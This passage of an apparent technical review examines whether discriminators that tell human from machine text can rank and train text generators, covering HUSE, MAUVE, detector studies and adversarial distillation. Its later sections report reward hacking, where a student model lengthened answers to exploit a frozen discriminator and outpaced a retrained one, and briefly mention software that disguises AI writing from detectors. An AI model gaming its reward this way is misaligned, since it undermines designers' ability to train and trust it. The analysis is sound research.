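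For each method, they paired 250,000 generated texts with 250,000 web texts and fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a pretrained network, to tell the two apart. They also trained a simple classifier that used only word counts. Untrained crowdworkers had done little better than guessing, so the human judges were university students who first worked through ten examples as a group. The table gives accuracy in percent on excerpts of 192 tokens.

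| Decoding | BERT | Word counts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88 | 79 | 64 |
| Nucleus | 81 | 60 | 77 |
| Plain sampling | 79 | 59 | 71 |

Top-k text was the easiest for BERT to detect and the hardest for people. The results for people are less certain for the other two methods, since the students judged only 50 excerpts from each. Ippolito and colleagues treat those two methods as equally difficult for people to detect.

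Unlikely words cause many of the errors that readers notice. Each has a low probability, but there are so many that plain sampling picks one fairly often, which can produce an odd phrase or a contradiction. Top-k sampling prevents most of these mistakes by never choosing such words, but it uses common words too often. By one measure, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of the probability in top-k text, while in human text it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can detect this slight excess of common words, though a reader can't notice it from one excerpt. Even the word-count classifier was right 79% of the time.

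Ippolito and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between quality as perceived by people and ease of detection. But their students also judged only whether a text was written by a human or a machine, and sometimes used shortcuts of their own. When they mistook human text for generated text, the excerpt often contained formatting errors left over from the web page, unrelated to the writing.

### The ranking depends on the discriminator

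Ippolito and colleagues also tested each discriminator on text from the other decoding methods. The rows show the training text, the columns show the test text, and the cells give accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Top-k | Nucleus | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| Nucleus | 79.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Plain sampling | 47.8 | 63.7 | 81.7 |
| Equal mix | 88.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 |

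The discriminator trained on top-k text ranks plain sampling best and top-k worst, while the one trained on plain samples gives exactly the reverse order. This is a serious problem for the proposal to evaluate a new system with other groups' discriminators, because each discriminator ranks systems higher when they are unlike the systems whose text it was trained on.

Training a new discriminator for each generator removes this bias, but the ranking can still depend on the discriminator's design. With 192-token excerpts, BERT detected top-k text more easily than plain samples. For the same size of GPT-2, Bakhtin and colleagues' fine-tuned discriminators detected plain samples more easily. The two experiments also differed in text length and in whether the generator started from a human-written word, so the discriminator may not be the only cause. Error rates measured under different conditions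 can't be used to rank two generators, and even under the same conditions a different discriminator might reverse the order.

### Quality and diversity in one number

Even a perfect discriminator's error rate would combine two faults, writing bad text and omitting kinds of text that people write. Suppose that 80% of people's reviews are praise and 20% are complaints. One generator writes gibberish a fifth of the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do. Another writes only praise, which is indistinguishable from people's praise. The total variation distance from people's reviews is 0.2 for both generators, so a discriminator can be at most 60% accurate on either.

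Readers would judge these generators very differently. A fifth of the first generator's reviews are worthless. Each of the second's is as good as a positive review written by a person, but the collection as a whole is unrealistic because it contains no negative reviews. That flaw matters to someone who wants a realistic sample of customers' opinions, but not to someone who wants one well-written review.

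The comparison becomes more lopsided if the grade uses only the generated texts, as it did in Gârbacea and colleagues' study. A perfect discriminator would catch only the gibberish from the first generator, which is 20% of its output. The second generator writes praise more often than people do, so the discriminator would label all praise as generated and catch 100% of that generator's output. The second generator would get the worst possible grade even though it writes no bad reviews. This is how a review generator that fools readers can have a detection rate of 98% or 100%.

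### Adding human ratings to the classifier

Hashimoto and colleagues designed HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), a measure that separates the two faults. It uses their classifier, which combines readers' ratings of typicality with the generator's probabilities. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right.

A second score, HUSE-Q, uses the ratings alone and measures quality as the raters perceive it. The diversity score is

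HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

If adding the generator's probabilities makes detection much easier, HUSE falls well below HUSE-Q and the diversity score is low. In the example, assuming raters recognise gibberish and find complaints as typical as praise, the gibberish generator would get 0.8 for quality and 1 for diversity. The generator that writes only praise would get 1 for quality and 0.8 for diversity. Both would have an overall HUSE of 0.8.

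Hashimoto and colleagues' news headlines show the same trade-off in a real system. At a temperature of 1.0, the classifier accuracies correspond to scores of 0.58 for quality and 0.95 for diversity. At 0.7, quality rises to 0.92 and diversity falls to 0.34. The overall score drops from 0.53 to 0.26, so someone who saw only that score would conclude that the lower temperature made the headlines worse.

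HUSE depends on its human ratings. Raters who judge how typical a headline is may score a dull one high and an original one low. HUSE also needs many ratings, as well as the generator's probability for each text. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out that it's unclear how to apply HUSE to decoding methods that give some texts a probability of zero. HUSE uses the logarithm of the probability, which is undefined at zero, so a complaint would have no valid score under the generator that writes only praise.

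### What MAUVE shows about discriminators

Pillutla and colleagues developed MAUVE as an automatic measure of how far generated text is from human text. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares the share of human and generated texts in each cluster. If P is the distribution of human text over the clusters and Q the distribution of generated text, MAUVE forms mixtures of the two,

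R = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

with λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, it calculates two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. KL(Q‖R) is large when the generator writes text that people rarely write, and KL(P‖R) is large when it misses text that people do write. Each mixture gives a point on a curve,

(exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R))),

where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve, and a value of 1 means that the distributions are identical.

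The curve distinguishes unrealistic text from missing variety, but the area under it combines the two. In the example, the two generators' curves are mirror images, so the areas under them are equal. If the clusters separated praise, complaints and gibberish perfectly, both generators would get the same MAUVE score.

MAUVE nevertheless agreed well with human judgments. Pillutla and colleagues took four sizes of GPT-2, each with plain and nucleus sampling, and had 214 crowdworkers compare pairs of continuations of web texts and choose which was more human-like, which more interesting and which more sensible. The rank correlation between MAUVE and the workers' ranking of the eight generators was 0.95 for human-like, 0.81 for interesting and 0.86 for sensible. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later reported 0.86, 0.71 and 0.76, using a revised estimate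 and a stricter correlation that allows for variation between runs.

Both papers also report figures for discriminator accuracy. In the 2021 paper, MAUVE's correlation with a discriminator's accuracy is 0.956 on news and 0.893 on stories. Human judgements covered only web text, and discriminators replaced human judges in the other two domains, so neither correlation measures how well a discriminator's error rate agrees with people.

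The figures still suggest that discriminators may rank generators much as people do. If the 0.952 correlation with people on web text and the 0.956 correlation with the discriminators on news had come from the same generators and the same kind of text, the discriminators' ranking would have had a correlation of at least 0.82 with the human one. But the generators and the kinds of text were different, so that minimum isn't guaranteed.

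A version of MAUVE that uses a classifier gives more direct evidence. The 2023 paper trained a classifier to separate human from generated web text, used its scores to estimate the density ratio, and calculated the whole curve from that ratio. This version's ranking had a correlation of 0.857 with the human ranking, the same as the standard version's. A classifier trained only on source labels can therefore help rank generators as people do. But the ranking came from the area under the curve, not from how often the classifier was wrong.

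The choice of generators may explain why these results look so much better than those for Amazon reviews. A larger GPT-2 model usually makes fewer mistakes and also comes closer to the human distribution, so human ratings and discriminator error rates can be expected to rise together. People rated nucleus-sampled text higher with each increase in model size. Bakhtin and colleagues' discriminators, tested on top-k text from the same four sizes, became less accurate with each increase. Ranking those models by discriminator error rate would therefore have matched the human order. Changing the temperature of a single model, however, can improve individual texts while moving the whole collection further from human writing.

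MAUVE's mistakes also fit this explanation. It ranked two of the 28 pairs of generators differently from people who judged which text was more human-like. Both times, it scored a smaller model with nucleus sampling above a larger one with plain sampling.

### Newer models

The comparisons with human rankings used review generators published before 2018 and GPT-2 models from 2019, so their correlations can't be carried over to current systems. People in the GPT-2 study rated human continuations far above the best generator's, with scores of 47 and 16 on a scale based on how often each won a comparison, so moving closer to human text was a reasonable way to improve. That isn't always true of newer systems, since the exam markers at Reading generally gave AI-written submissions higher grades than the students' own. A generator that writes better than the people it is compared with could lower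 its detection rate by writing worse.

Near-perfect detection also makes the ranking unreliable. Xia and colleagues' detectors made almost no mistakes on new texts of the kind they had trained on, for any of the seven newer language models. If a discriminator catches 498 of 500 texts from one generator and 499 of 500 from another, a single text decides which generator ranks higher. Harder tests, such as shorter excerpts or text from unfamiliar domains, would produce more errors, but the ranking would then depend on which test the researcher chose. The 2025 and 2026 studies by Xia and colleagues, Stowe and Patil, and Thorat and Caines concentrate on detection and transfer, so they don't establish whether readers prefer the newer generators that are hardest to detect.

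## Ranking individual texts by their discriminator score

A generator's detection rate is an average over hundreds of texts, but picking the better of two reviews requires each review's score to reflect its quality. The strongest evidence that individual scores can do this comes from web pages. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues applied detectors trained to recognise GPT-2's output to ordinary web pages. The detectors had never trained on quality labels, yet pages they scored as more human tended to get higher ratings from readers, with a correlation of 0.74 for the better detector.

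### Half a billion web pages

The better detector was OpenAI's, a version of RoBERTa with 356 million parameters. The other followed a method called GLTR and used much less information. It used GPT-2 to rank every possible token at each position in a text, counted how many of the actual tokens fell into each of four rank bands, and gave those four counts to a logistic regression.

Bahri and colleagues started with a random sample of 500 million English pages and dropped those with fewer than 7,500 characters. For each detector, they took 35 pages from each of three parts of its score range: the 0.5% scored as most human-like, 0.5% from the middle, and the 0.5% scored as most machine-like. Two people rated each page 0 if it was incomprehensible or illogical, 1 if comprehensible but poorly written, and 2 if reasonably well written. One page, rated 0, mixes advertisements for weight-loss products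 with fragments of a story about an emperor's army. Another, rated 2, is a complaint about an advertisement in which a woman twirls through Paris traffic.

For comparison, the researchers trained a spam classifier on labeled emails from the energy company Enron and ran it on the same pages.

| Judge | Correlation with ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.82 |
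| Spam classifier on the same pages | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
| GLTR-based detector | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| Spam classifier on the same pages | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.66 |

The choice of pages makes these correlations hard to interpret. Two thirds of the pages came from the extreme ends of the detector's range, where a relationship is easiest to see. If ratings rise linearly with a page's percentile, with the same scatter at every percentile, a correlation of 0.74 in this sample corresponds to about 0.61 across all long pages.

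The correlation could also come from a much weaker detector. Suppose a detector recognises only gibberish, so that raters give a 0 to every page in the slice it scores as most machine-like and a 2 to every other page. The correlation would be 0.87, higher than the real result, even though the detector couldn't rank the other 99.5% of pages at all. We would need the average rating in each slice, not just a single correlation, to tell which case is closer to the truth.

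The design also favours the detectors over the spam classifier. Each set contained pages with extreme scores from the detector under test, but those pages didn't necessarily have extreme scores from the spam classifier. The spam classifier was also trained on office emails, so the comparison doesn't show that a discriminator beats a classifier trained on quality ratings of web pages.

The rating scale mostly measures comprehensibility. A page needs only to be reasonably well written, with few errors, to get the top grade of 2, so the hasty review of the paperback and the longer, more careful one would probably both get it. The detector flagged pages of about 3,000 characters most often, but the raters read only pages more than twice that long. The detector had scored only the first 512 tokens of each page they read.

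The larger problem is that nobody knew which pages were written by people and which by software. When Bahri and colleagues inspected the most machine-like 0.01%, they found text that seemed to have been translated from English into another language and back, sites selling essays to students, strings of search keywords, and nonsense hidden in pornographic pages. Software may have produced much of this. The share of flagged pages also jumped at the start of 2019, and the researchers suggest that better text-generating technology may be the reason. If the low-quality pages were mostly machine-written, the detector's scores could have correlated with quality just because it was telling machine text from human text, as it was trained to do. The study doesn't report a correlation among pages known to be written by people.

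This may not matter for filtering a web crawl, because a detector that finds incoherent pages without needing quality labels is useful whether people or machines wrote them. But ranking comprehensible pages by how well people wrote them is a different task, and this experiment hardly tested it.

### Choosing among one model's continuations

The residual models multiply a language model's probabilities by the exponential of a discriminator's logit. They provide a test in which one language model writes all the candidates, so the discriminator can't succeed just by separating human text from generated text.

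In the human evaluation by Deng and colleagues, the language model wrote 10,000 continuations of the first 120 tokens of a news passage, using top-k sampling with k = 10. The discriminator scored them all, and the system picked one at random, with a continuation with a logit of 3 about 20 times as likely to be picked as one with a logit of 0. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared this continuation with one from another system and chose the more reasonable extension of the opening. Three workers judged each of 333 openings. The last column below shows how often a system got more votes than the basic language model, with ties counting against it.

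| System | Perplexity on news | Preferred to basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic language model | 17.6 | – |
| Larger language model | 15.7 | 46.8% |
| Basic model + one-directional discriminator | 15.6 | 52.9% |
| Basic model + bidirectional discriminator | 14.6 | 56.3% |
| Basic model + larger bidirectional discriminator | 14.0 | 58.9% |

The larger language model had considerably lower perplexity on human text than the basic one, but the workers didn't prefer its writing. Lower perplexity alone therefore doesn't explain why they liked the texts that the bidirectional discriminators chose. Deng and colleagues suspect that language models and discriminators that read in one direction leave flaws that people notice easily, and that these flaws hide the benefit of lower perplexity.

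Even a large difference in quality might produce only a modest preference here, because readers can judge little from forty tokens of news. When the workers compared real continuations with those of the strongest combined system, they preferred the real ones only 55.2% of the time. A preference of 56% to 59% seems small for a choice from 10,000 candidates, but it is no smaller than that one.

The choice of judges probably helped the discriminator. Before the experiment, Deng and colleagues gave workers a qualifying test in which one of the two continuations was real, and kept the half who picked the real one most often, 26 people. During the experiment, one comparison in four had a known answer, and if a worker got it wrong, the votes that went with it were discarded. Someone who preferred fluent generated text to real news would have been unlikely to qualify. The experiment shows that the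 discriminator agrees with people who are good at recognising real text, and ordinary readers might agree with it less.

According to the paper, the discriminator has mainly learned the patterns of generated text, so reweighting improves the output mostly by removing the worst samples. In an article about detox diets, the lowest-scoring continuation listed "nuts like walnuts, walnuts and walnuts" among foods that contain toxins. Another passage broke off after the words "a legally binding and". The language model gave a 39% probability to repeating "binding", and adding the discriminator reduced this to 18%. Readers dislike such repetitions, so avoiding them improves the text.

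The discriminator was less reliable when a continuation was fluent but wrong for its context. One passage listed the dates of companies' earnings reports. The combined system added a few more companies and then jumped to a story about a woman whose nose and mouth were taped as a punishment. All three judges preferred the larger language model's version, which continued the list. Some of the news passages ran from the end of one article into the start of the next, so the discriminator may have classified a sudden change of subject as real text.

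### Ranking people's replies on Reddit

Deng and colleagues' candidates were all machine-generated. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a discriminator on pairs of human-written texts. They collected pairs of Reddit comments that answered the same post within an hour of each other but got different amounts of feedback, measured by direct replies, the length of the conversation that followed, and upvotes minus downvotes. The time limit matters because early comments get more of all three.

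They trained one model on each kind of feedback and two discriminators to recognise human replies. The first discriminator learned to tell a post's real reply from a random human comment from elsewhere, which is mainly a test of relevance. The second also learned from replies generated by DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the right reply. Guessing would get 50%.

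| Judge | More direct replies | Longer conversation | More upvotes | Human, not generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on that feedback | 76.4 | 70.1 | 68.3 | – |
| Length of the reply | 59.5 | 54.3 | 53.1 | – |
| Discriminator, random replies only | 55.8 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 41.3 |
| Discriminator, random and generated | 56.0 | 55.8 | 52.2 | 88.0 |

The two bottom rows come close to a controlled experiment. Training on generated replies raised the discriminator's accuracy at recognising them from 41.3% to 88.0%, but its ability to rank human replies barely changed, and for upvotes it didn't change at all. What it learned about DialoGPT's writing was almost no help in deciding which of two human replies was better, and counting words worked better than the discriminator on two of the three measures.

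The discriminator's positive examples were 5.3 million highly rated human replies, chosen because DialoGPT's ordinary output was already hard to tell from human replies in some tests. Even with the advantage of training on the difference between good human replies and generated ones, it learned little that separated good human replies from poor ones.

Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, since people also upvote jokes, popular opinions and useful links. But the model trained on upvotes predicted them correctly 68.3% of the time, so they are partly predictable from the text. With about 5,000 test pairs, the discriminator's 52.2% is probably better than chance, but only slightly.

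Learning to tell generated replies from human ones hardly helped a model predict which replies people would respond to, but learning transferred better in the other direction. The three models trained on feedback preferred the human reply to the generated one in 64% to 67% of pairs, even though they had never trained on generated text. DialoGPT's replies were presumably blander, and the models had learned that bland replies such as "lol" or "awesome" get little response.

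The result was very different when machines had written both replies. Gao and colleagues showed five judges 1,000 such pairs and asked which reply they would rather send or receive. A weighted combination of the three feedback models matched the judges' choices on 62.9% of pairs. Multiplying this combination by the discriminator's score raised the match to 79.2% and increased the correlation with the judges' preferences from 0.20 to 0.52.

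The discriminator was very useful for ranking a machine's replies, even though it couldn't rank people's. Gao and colleagues didn't test the discriminator alone on these pairs, and some of the gain may come from its training on random replies, which taught it to reject irrelevant ones. Still, the gain is much larger than any it achieved on pairs of human replies. Some machine-written replies are off topic or make no sense, and a discriminator can recognise those. Two human replies to the same post rarely differ in that way.

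### Literary excerpts and two kinds of reader

The generators in these studies date from 2019 and 2020, and made mistakes that newer ones rarely make. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected detector scores and reader preferences for text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. The models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one generated, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. The judges also included 516 college-educated general readers.

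In the first round, the models received only the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram, a commercial detector, scored the passages, and a score above 0.9 counted as "AI". It never flagged a human passage. The preference figures below are for overall writing quality, and those in the first row are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

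| Generated passages | Flagged by Pangram | Chosen by trained writers | Chosen by general readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 97% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on one author | 3% | 58% | 70% |

For the prompted passages, Pangram's classification usually matched the trained writers' preference and more often than not contradicted the general readers'. Both groups read the same passages, so whether the detector appears to measure quality depends on which group's judgement is used. The trained writers are arguably the better-informed readers, and they agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers. But they had also written the human passages that were compared with the generated ones, and they may share tastes that their programmes taught them.

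Chakrabarty and colleagues report that higher Pangram scores strongly predicted rejection by the trained writers. In a logistic regression, the coefficient was −2.01, so going from a score of 0 to a score of 1 multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^−2.01, or 0.13. The study's odds ratio for generated passages compared with human ones, calculated without the detector, is also 0.13. The general readers' figures match too, since their coefficient works out at 0.60, which multiplies the odds by 1.82, the same as their odds ratio for generated passages. The scores may therefore predict readers' choices only because they separate generated passages from human ones, which would not show that the detector can rank passages by quality.

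One would expect this match if Pangram's score did little more than indicate the source. Nearly all the prompted passages scored above 0.9 and no human passage did, so scores varied little within either group. The regression is therefore no evidence that, among generated passages or among human ones, those that scored as more human were better written.

The fine-tuned passages can't settle this either. There were only 30 of them, so the 3% that Pangram flagged is a single passage. They are mainly useful for showing that machine-generated text need not be worse than human writing, since both groups preferred them to the human passages. Detectability and the trained writers' disapproval both fell after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changed many things about the writing at once.

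One of those things was clichés, whose density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained writers' choices before fine-tuning, and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards. A cliché can therefore be both a sign of machine writing and a fault, at least to a trained writer. Clichés and two other stylistic features together accounted for only about a quarter of the link.

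Two further studies suggest that a detector can give better writing a worse score. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared detection rates with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Text from the higher-rated models was slightly easier to detect, which the paper attributes to polished AI writing having a more distinctive style. However, this compares models rather than single texts, and visitors vote on much more than prose. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram gave original scientific abstracts scores near 0, but many scored high after light editing by an AI. Software designed to disguise AI writing lowered the scores of AI-written abstracts from near 1 towards 0. The scores don't show whether either kind of editing made the abstracts better or worse.

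### When the score follows quality

A simple hypothetical discriminator can reproduce most of this pattern. Suppose it is trained on reviews from a generator that often repeats phrases but never misspells a word, and from people who do the opposite. It learns to subtract 2 from a review's logit for each repeated phrase and add 1 for each misspelling. Suppose also that readers dislike both faults equally.

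The discriminator assigns logits of 0, −2, −4 and −6 to generated reviews with zero, one, two and three repetitions, which ranks them in the order a reader would choose. The same discriminator assigns logits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to human reviews with zero, one, two and three misspellings, which is the reverse of a reader's order.

Real discriminators use thousands of features, most of which have little to do with quality. But the example explains why a discriminator could help choose among DialoGPT's replies or a news model's continuations, where the bad candidates contained the errors it had learned to recognise. It also explains why the correlation was so high for web pages, since keyword spam and garbled translations resemble the failures of a weak language model, whatever produced them. People's replies on Reddit seldom have those faults. A good question or a useful answer is more likely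 to make one reply better than another, and telling real text from generated text didn't require the discriminator to recognise either.

The score is least reliable when used to compare fluent generated text with clumsy human text. In the example, a flawless review scores 0.5 whether a person or a model wrote it, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two. A human review with three misspellings scores 0.95, and correcting each misspelling would lower its score.

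If the generator in the example stops repeating itself, all of its reviews have a logit of 0 and the discriminator can't rank them. A new discriminator trained on the improved generator's reviews would again distinguish them from human writing if any differences remained, but those differences might be matters of taste, as with the passages that general readers chose and trained writers rejected.

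## Training a generator on the discriminator's score

A score that ranks a generator's texts well can still fail as a training reward, because training makes the generator write more of whatever scores highest, including kinds of text it rarely wrote before. For example, if the reward favours longer reviews, the generator will write longer and longer ones unless something limits their length.

### The training loop

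Suppose the generator samples four reviews of the paperback, and the discriminator scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, so the first three reviews are below average and the last is 0.4 above it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the generator's weights to make the last review more probable and the others less probable. The discriminator trains on the new reviews, labeled "generated", together with real ones, and the generator samples again.

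The recent studies below all use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each text only with others written for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all four scores would change nothing. Most of their experiments also penalize the generator when its probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model it started from.

The loop comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, in which Ho and Ermon (2016) wanted a program to learn a behaviour from an expert's examples, without consulting the expert again and without a reward. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes the generator's place. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the policy acts, the discriminator learns to tell its actions from the expert's, and the policy then changes to make that harder. Li and colleagues' dialogue system and MLE SeqGAN learned in a similar way. People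 tended to recognise MLE SeqGAN's reviews as fake.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), if the generator succeeds completely, the discriminator gives every text a score of 0.5, as in the theory for images. The discriminator can then no longer rank texts.

### Frozen and retrained discriminators

Without the retraining step, the discriminator is frozen, and its scores stay the same however much the generator changes. In the example with four kinds of text, error-filled rambling had the highest score because people wrote it six times as often as the generator did. A generator trained on that frozen score, with no penalty for changing, would end up writing only rambling. If the discriminator kept training, the score for rambling would drop below 0.5 once the generator rambled more often than people do, and training would then push the generator toward other kinds of text.

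A penalty for changing can also hold the generator back. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the best generator for a fixed reward r and a penalty of strength β:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

If r is a perfect discriminator's logit and β is 1, this correction turns the generator's distribution into the real one, with 30% rambling. If β is 0.5, every ratio is squared, and the generator overshoots the real distribution, writing 69% rambling, 17% vivid text, 14% plain text and less than 1% loops. A weaker penalty moves it even closer to pure rambling.

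*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen discriminator with a retrained one. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", in this case OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which supplies answers but not the probabilities behind them. In the paper's method, generative adversarial distillation, the student is the generator and the teacher's answers are the real text. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student's.

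For the frozen version, they first trained the discriminator on the output of an unchanging student, then used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the main test prompts averaged 329. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted. The frozen discriminator had probably been trained on few student answers that long, so it hadn't learned to reject them. With a retrained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

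Retraining didn't entirely stop the drift in length. On the main test prompts, all five students wrote answers 11% to 36% longer after adversarial training than before, and longer than their teacher's. Chi and colleagues write that the method maintains the original model's lengths, which is more accurate on some of their other test sets. They also picked the highest-scoring version of each student from those whose answers had an acceptable length, so they were still guarding against length drift themselves.

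### When imitation improves the student

Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer against a reference answer, with 50 meaning the two are equally good. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers and 52.1 after adversarial training. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. GPT-4o's instructions listed "level of detail" as a criterion, which may have favoured the longer answers. But human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained students, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up.

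The assumption that text that looks real is good is more plausible here because GPT-5-Chat is better than a small student in most respects. Most differences that a discriminator can find between their texts are therefore also differences in quality, so a higher density ratio is much more likely to mean a better text than it is with Amazon reviews.

The student with ordinary fine-tuning shared more word sequences with its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, than the adversarially trained student did, yet GPT-4o rated it lower. The adversarially trained student's advantage therefore did not come from copying the teacher's wording. Using a larger discriminator didn't help either. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, which Chi and colleagues attribute to an imbalance between the student and the discriminator.

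Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other judges in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They trained two students on the same GPT-5-Chat answers and had three language models rate the students. For the Qwen student, adversarial training beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.9 points, depending on the judge, compared with about 1.7 from the original study's figures. For the Llama student, the gain was between 1.1 and 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 originally. Adversarial training scored higher with every judge, but the choice of judge can make the improvement look substantial or negligible.

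### A score that depends on the generator's past

Retraining the discriminator changes the reward as the student trains. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs with the original method, the discriminator's accuracy on the student's latest answers averaged 89%, but it fell below 50% six times in 748 steps. Each time, the discriminator gave the student's answers higher scores than GPT-5-Chat's more often than not, and the student had learned to exploit the discriminator faster than the discriminator could adapt.

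To remedy this, Ma and colleagues drew half of the student answers in each discriminator batch from a pool of earlier answers, covering about the last 16 steps. Changing the pool changes the reward, because the best score is again the logarithm of a density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. Here the ratio is between the teacher's answers and the student answers used to train the discriminator.

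In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the opposite. If all the student answers used for training come from the current student, a perfect discriminator scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If half come from recent versions of the student that gave each answer half the time, the student answers are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01, although neither answer has changed.

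The pool reduced the drops below 50% from six to one and raised both students' average scores by another 1.0 to 2.0 points with every judge. The steadier reward was more useful, although it describes the current student less exactly.

### Correctness multiplied by the discriminator's score

Instead of relying on the discriminator alone, Damani and colleagues combined it with a check of whether the output is correct. They call the method VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward is

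R = correct × D,

where "correct" is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the output is real. A bug fix that fails its tests earns nothing, however human it looks. One that passes earns more if it resembles a programmer's fix.

The average reward is the share of outputs that pass, multiplied by the average score of those that do. Damani and colleagues considered using the logit as the score instead of the probability, but a perfect discriminator's average logit is never above zero. If passing outputs had an average logit of −1, a generator with a 50% pass rate would get −0.5 and one with a 65% pass rate would get −0.65, so becoming more accurate would lower its reward. The probability avoids this because it is always positive. It also can't exceed 1, which keeps a single odd output from dominating an update.

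Of the generated outputs, the discriminator trains only on those that pass. Failed outputs get no reward, and training on them could lead it to focus on recognising obvious failures. Its training also pauses whenever it identifies at least 80% of the latest outputs correctly, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator. Half of its generated examples are recent, and the other half are sampled at random from all the passing outputs so far.

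### Bug fixes that look human but don't work

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests, each with tests and a fix written by a person. The generator, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, was told to correct the code without rewriting it from scratch. Training with VARL raised its accuracy on 500 test programs from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed about as small as people's. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model began rewriting whole programs despite the instruction.

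A version trained on the discriminator's score without the tests kept its edits small, but its accuracy didn't improve. This is the most informative result about whether the discriminator learned what good text is.

Learning to recognise correct programs would have helped the discriminator tell human fixes from generated ones, because in this version its generated examples included the failures. If all the human fixes worked and half of the generated ones didn't, it could classify every human fix and half of the generated ones correctly just by recognising failing programs, for an accuracy of 75%. It also received the problem statement and the faulty program, so it had the information it needed. Damani and colleagues conclude that style is easier to learn from the demonstrations, because the size of an edit is visible in the code while correctness is only implicit.

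One program in the test set misuses Python's sort command, which leaves a variable empty, and uses a symbol for "to the power of" that doesn't mean that in Python. A model fine-tuned on human fixes corrected the symbol but not the sorting mistake, so the program still failed. VARL's model corrected both. The two fixes differ by a few characters and both look like small repairs a person would make, so a discriminator would have to work out what the program does to score VARL's fix higher.

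The combination works because running the tests easily separates correct fixes from incorrect ones, while the discriminator rewards resemblance to human edits. Small edits are part of quality here because a programmer has to read the fix, but that judgment came from the researchers. The discriminator would have rewarded sprawling fixes if the human fixes had been sprawling.

### Stories and summaries of stories

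Stories can't be checked with tests, so Damani and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for the "correct" part of the reward. It compared each generated story with a human one for the same prompt and chose the better. The human stories were high-scoring posts from a Reddit writing forum. A different judge, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation on 200 prompts.

VARL raised the share of generated stories that GPT-5.5 preferred to the human ones from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdicts alone raised it slightly more, but the stories were much less varied. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the other stories. The discriminator counteracts this because a tone that becomes too common in generated stories helps it identify them as generated. Training on the discriminator's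 score without Gemini's verdicts raised the share GPT-5.5 preferred only marginally.

The discriminator in these experiments read Gemini's short descriptions of the stories. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The generator changed the length of its stories, the discriminator adjusted, and the length swung back and forth during training. The judge's verdicts were also worse than with descriptions. A shortcut like length only distorts the scores on a fixed set of texts, but in a training loop it also directs the generator's training toward length and away from everything else.

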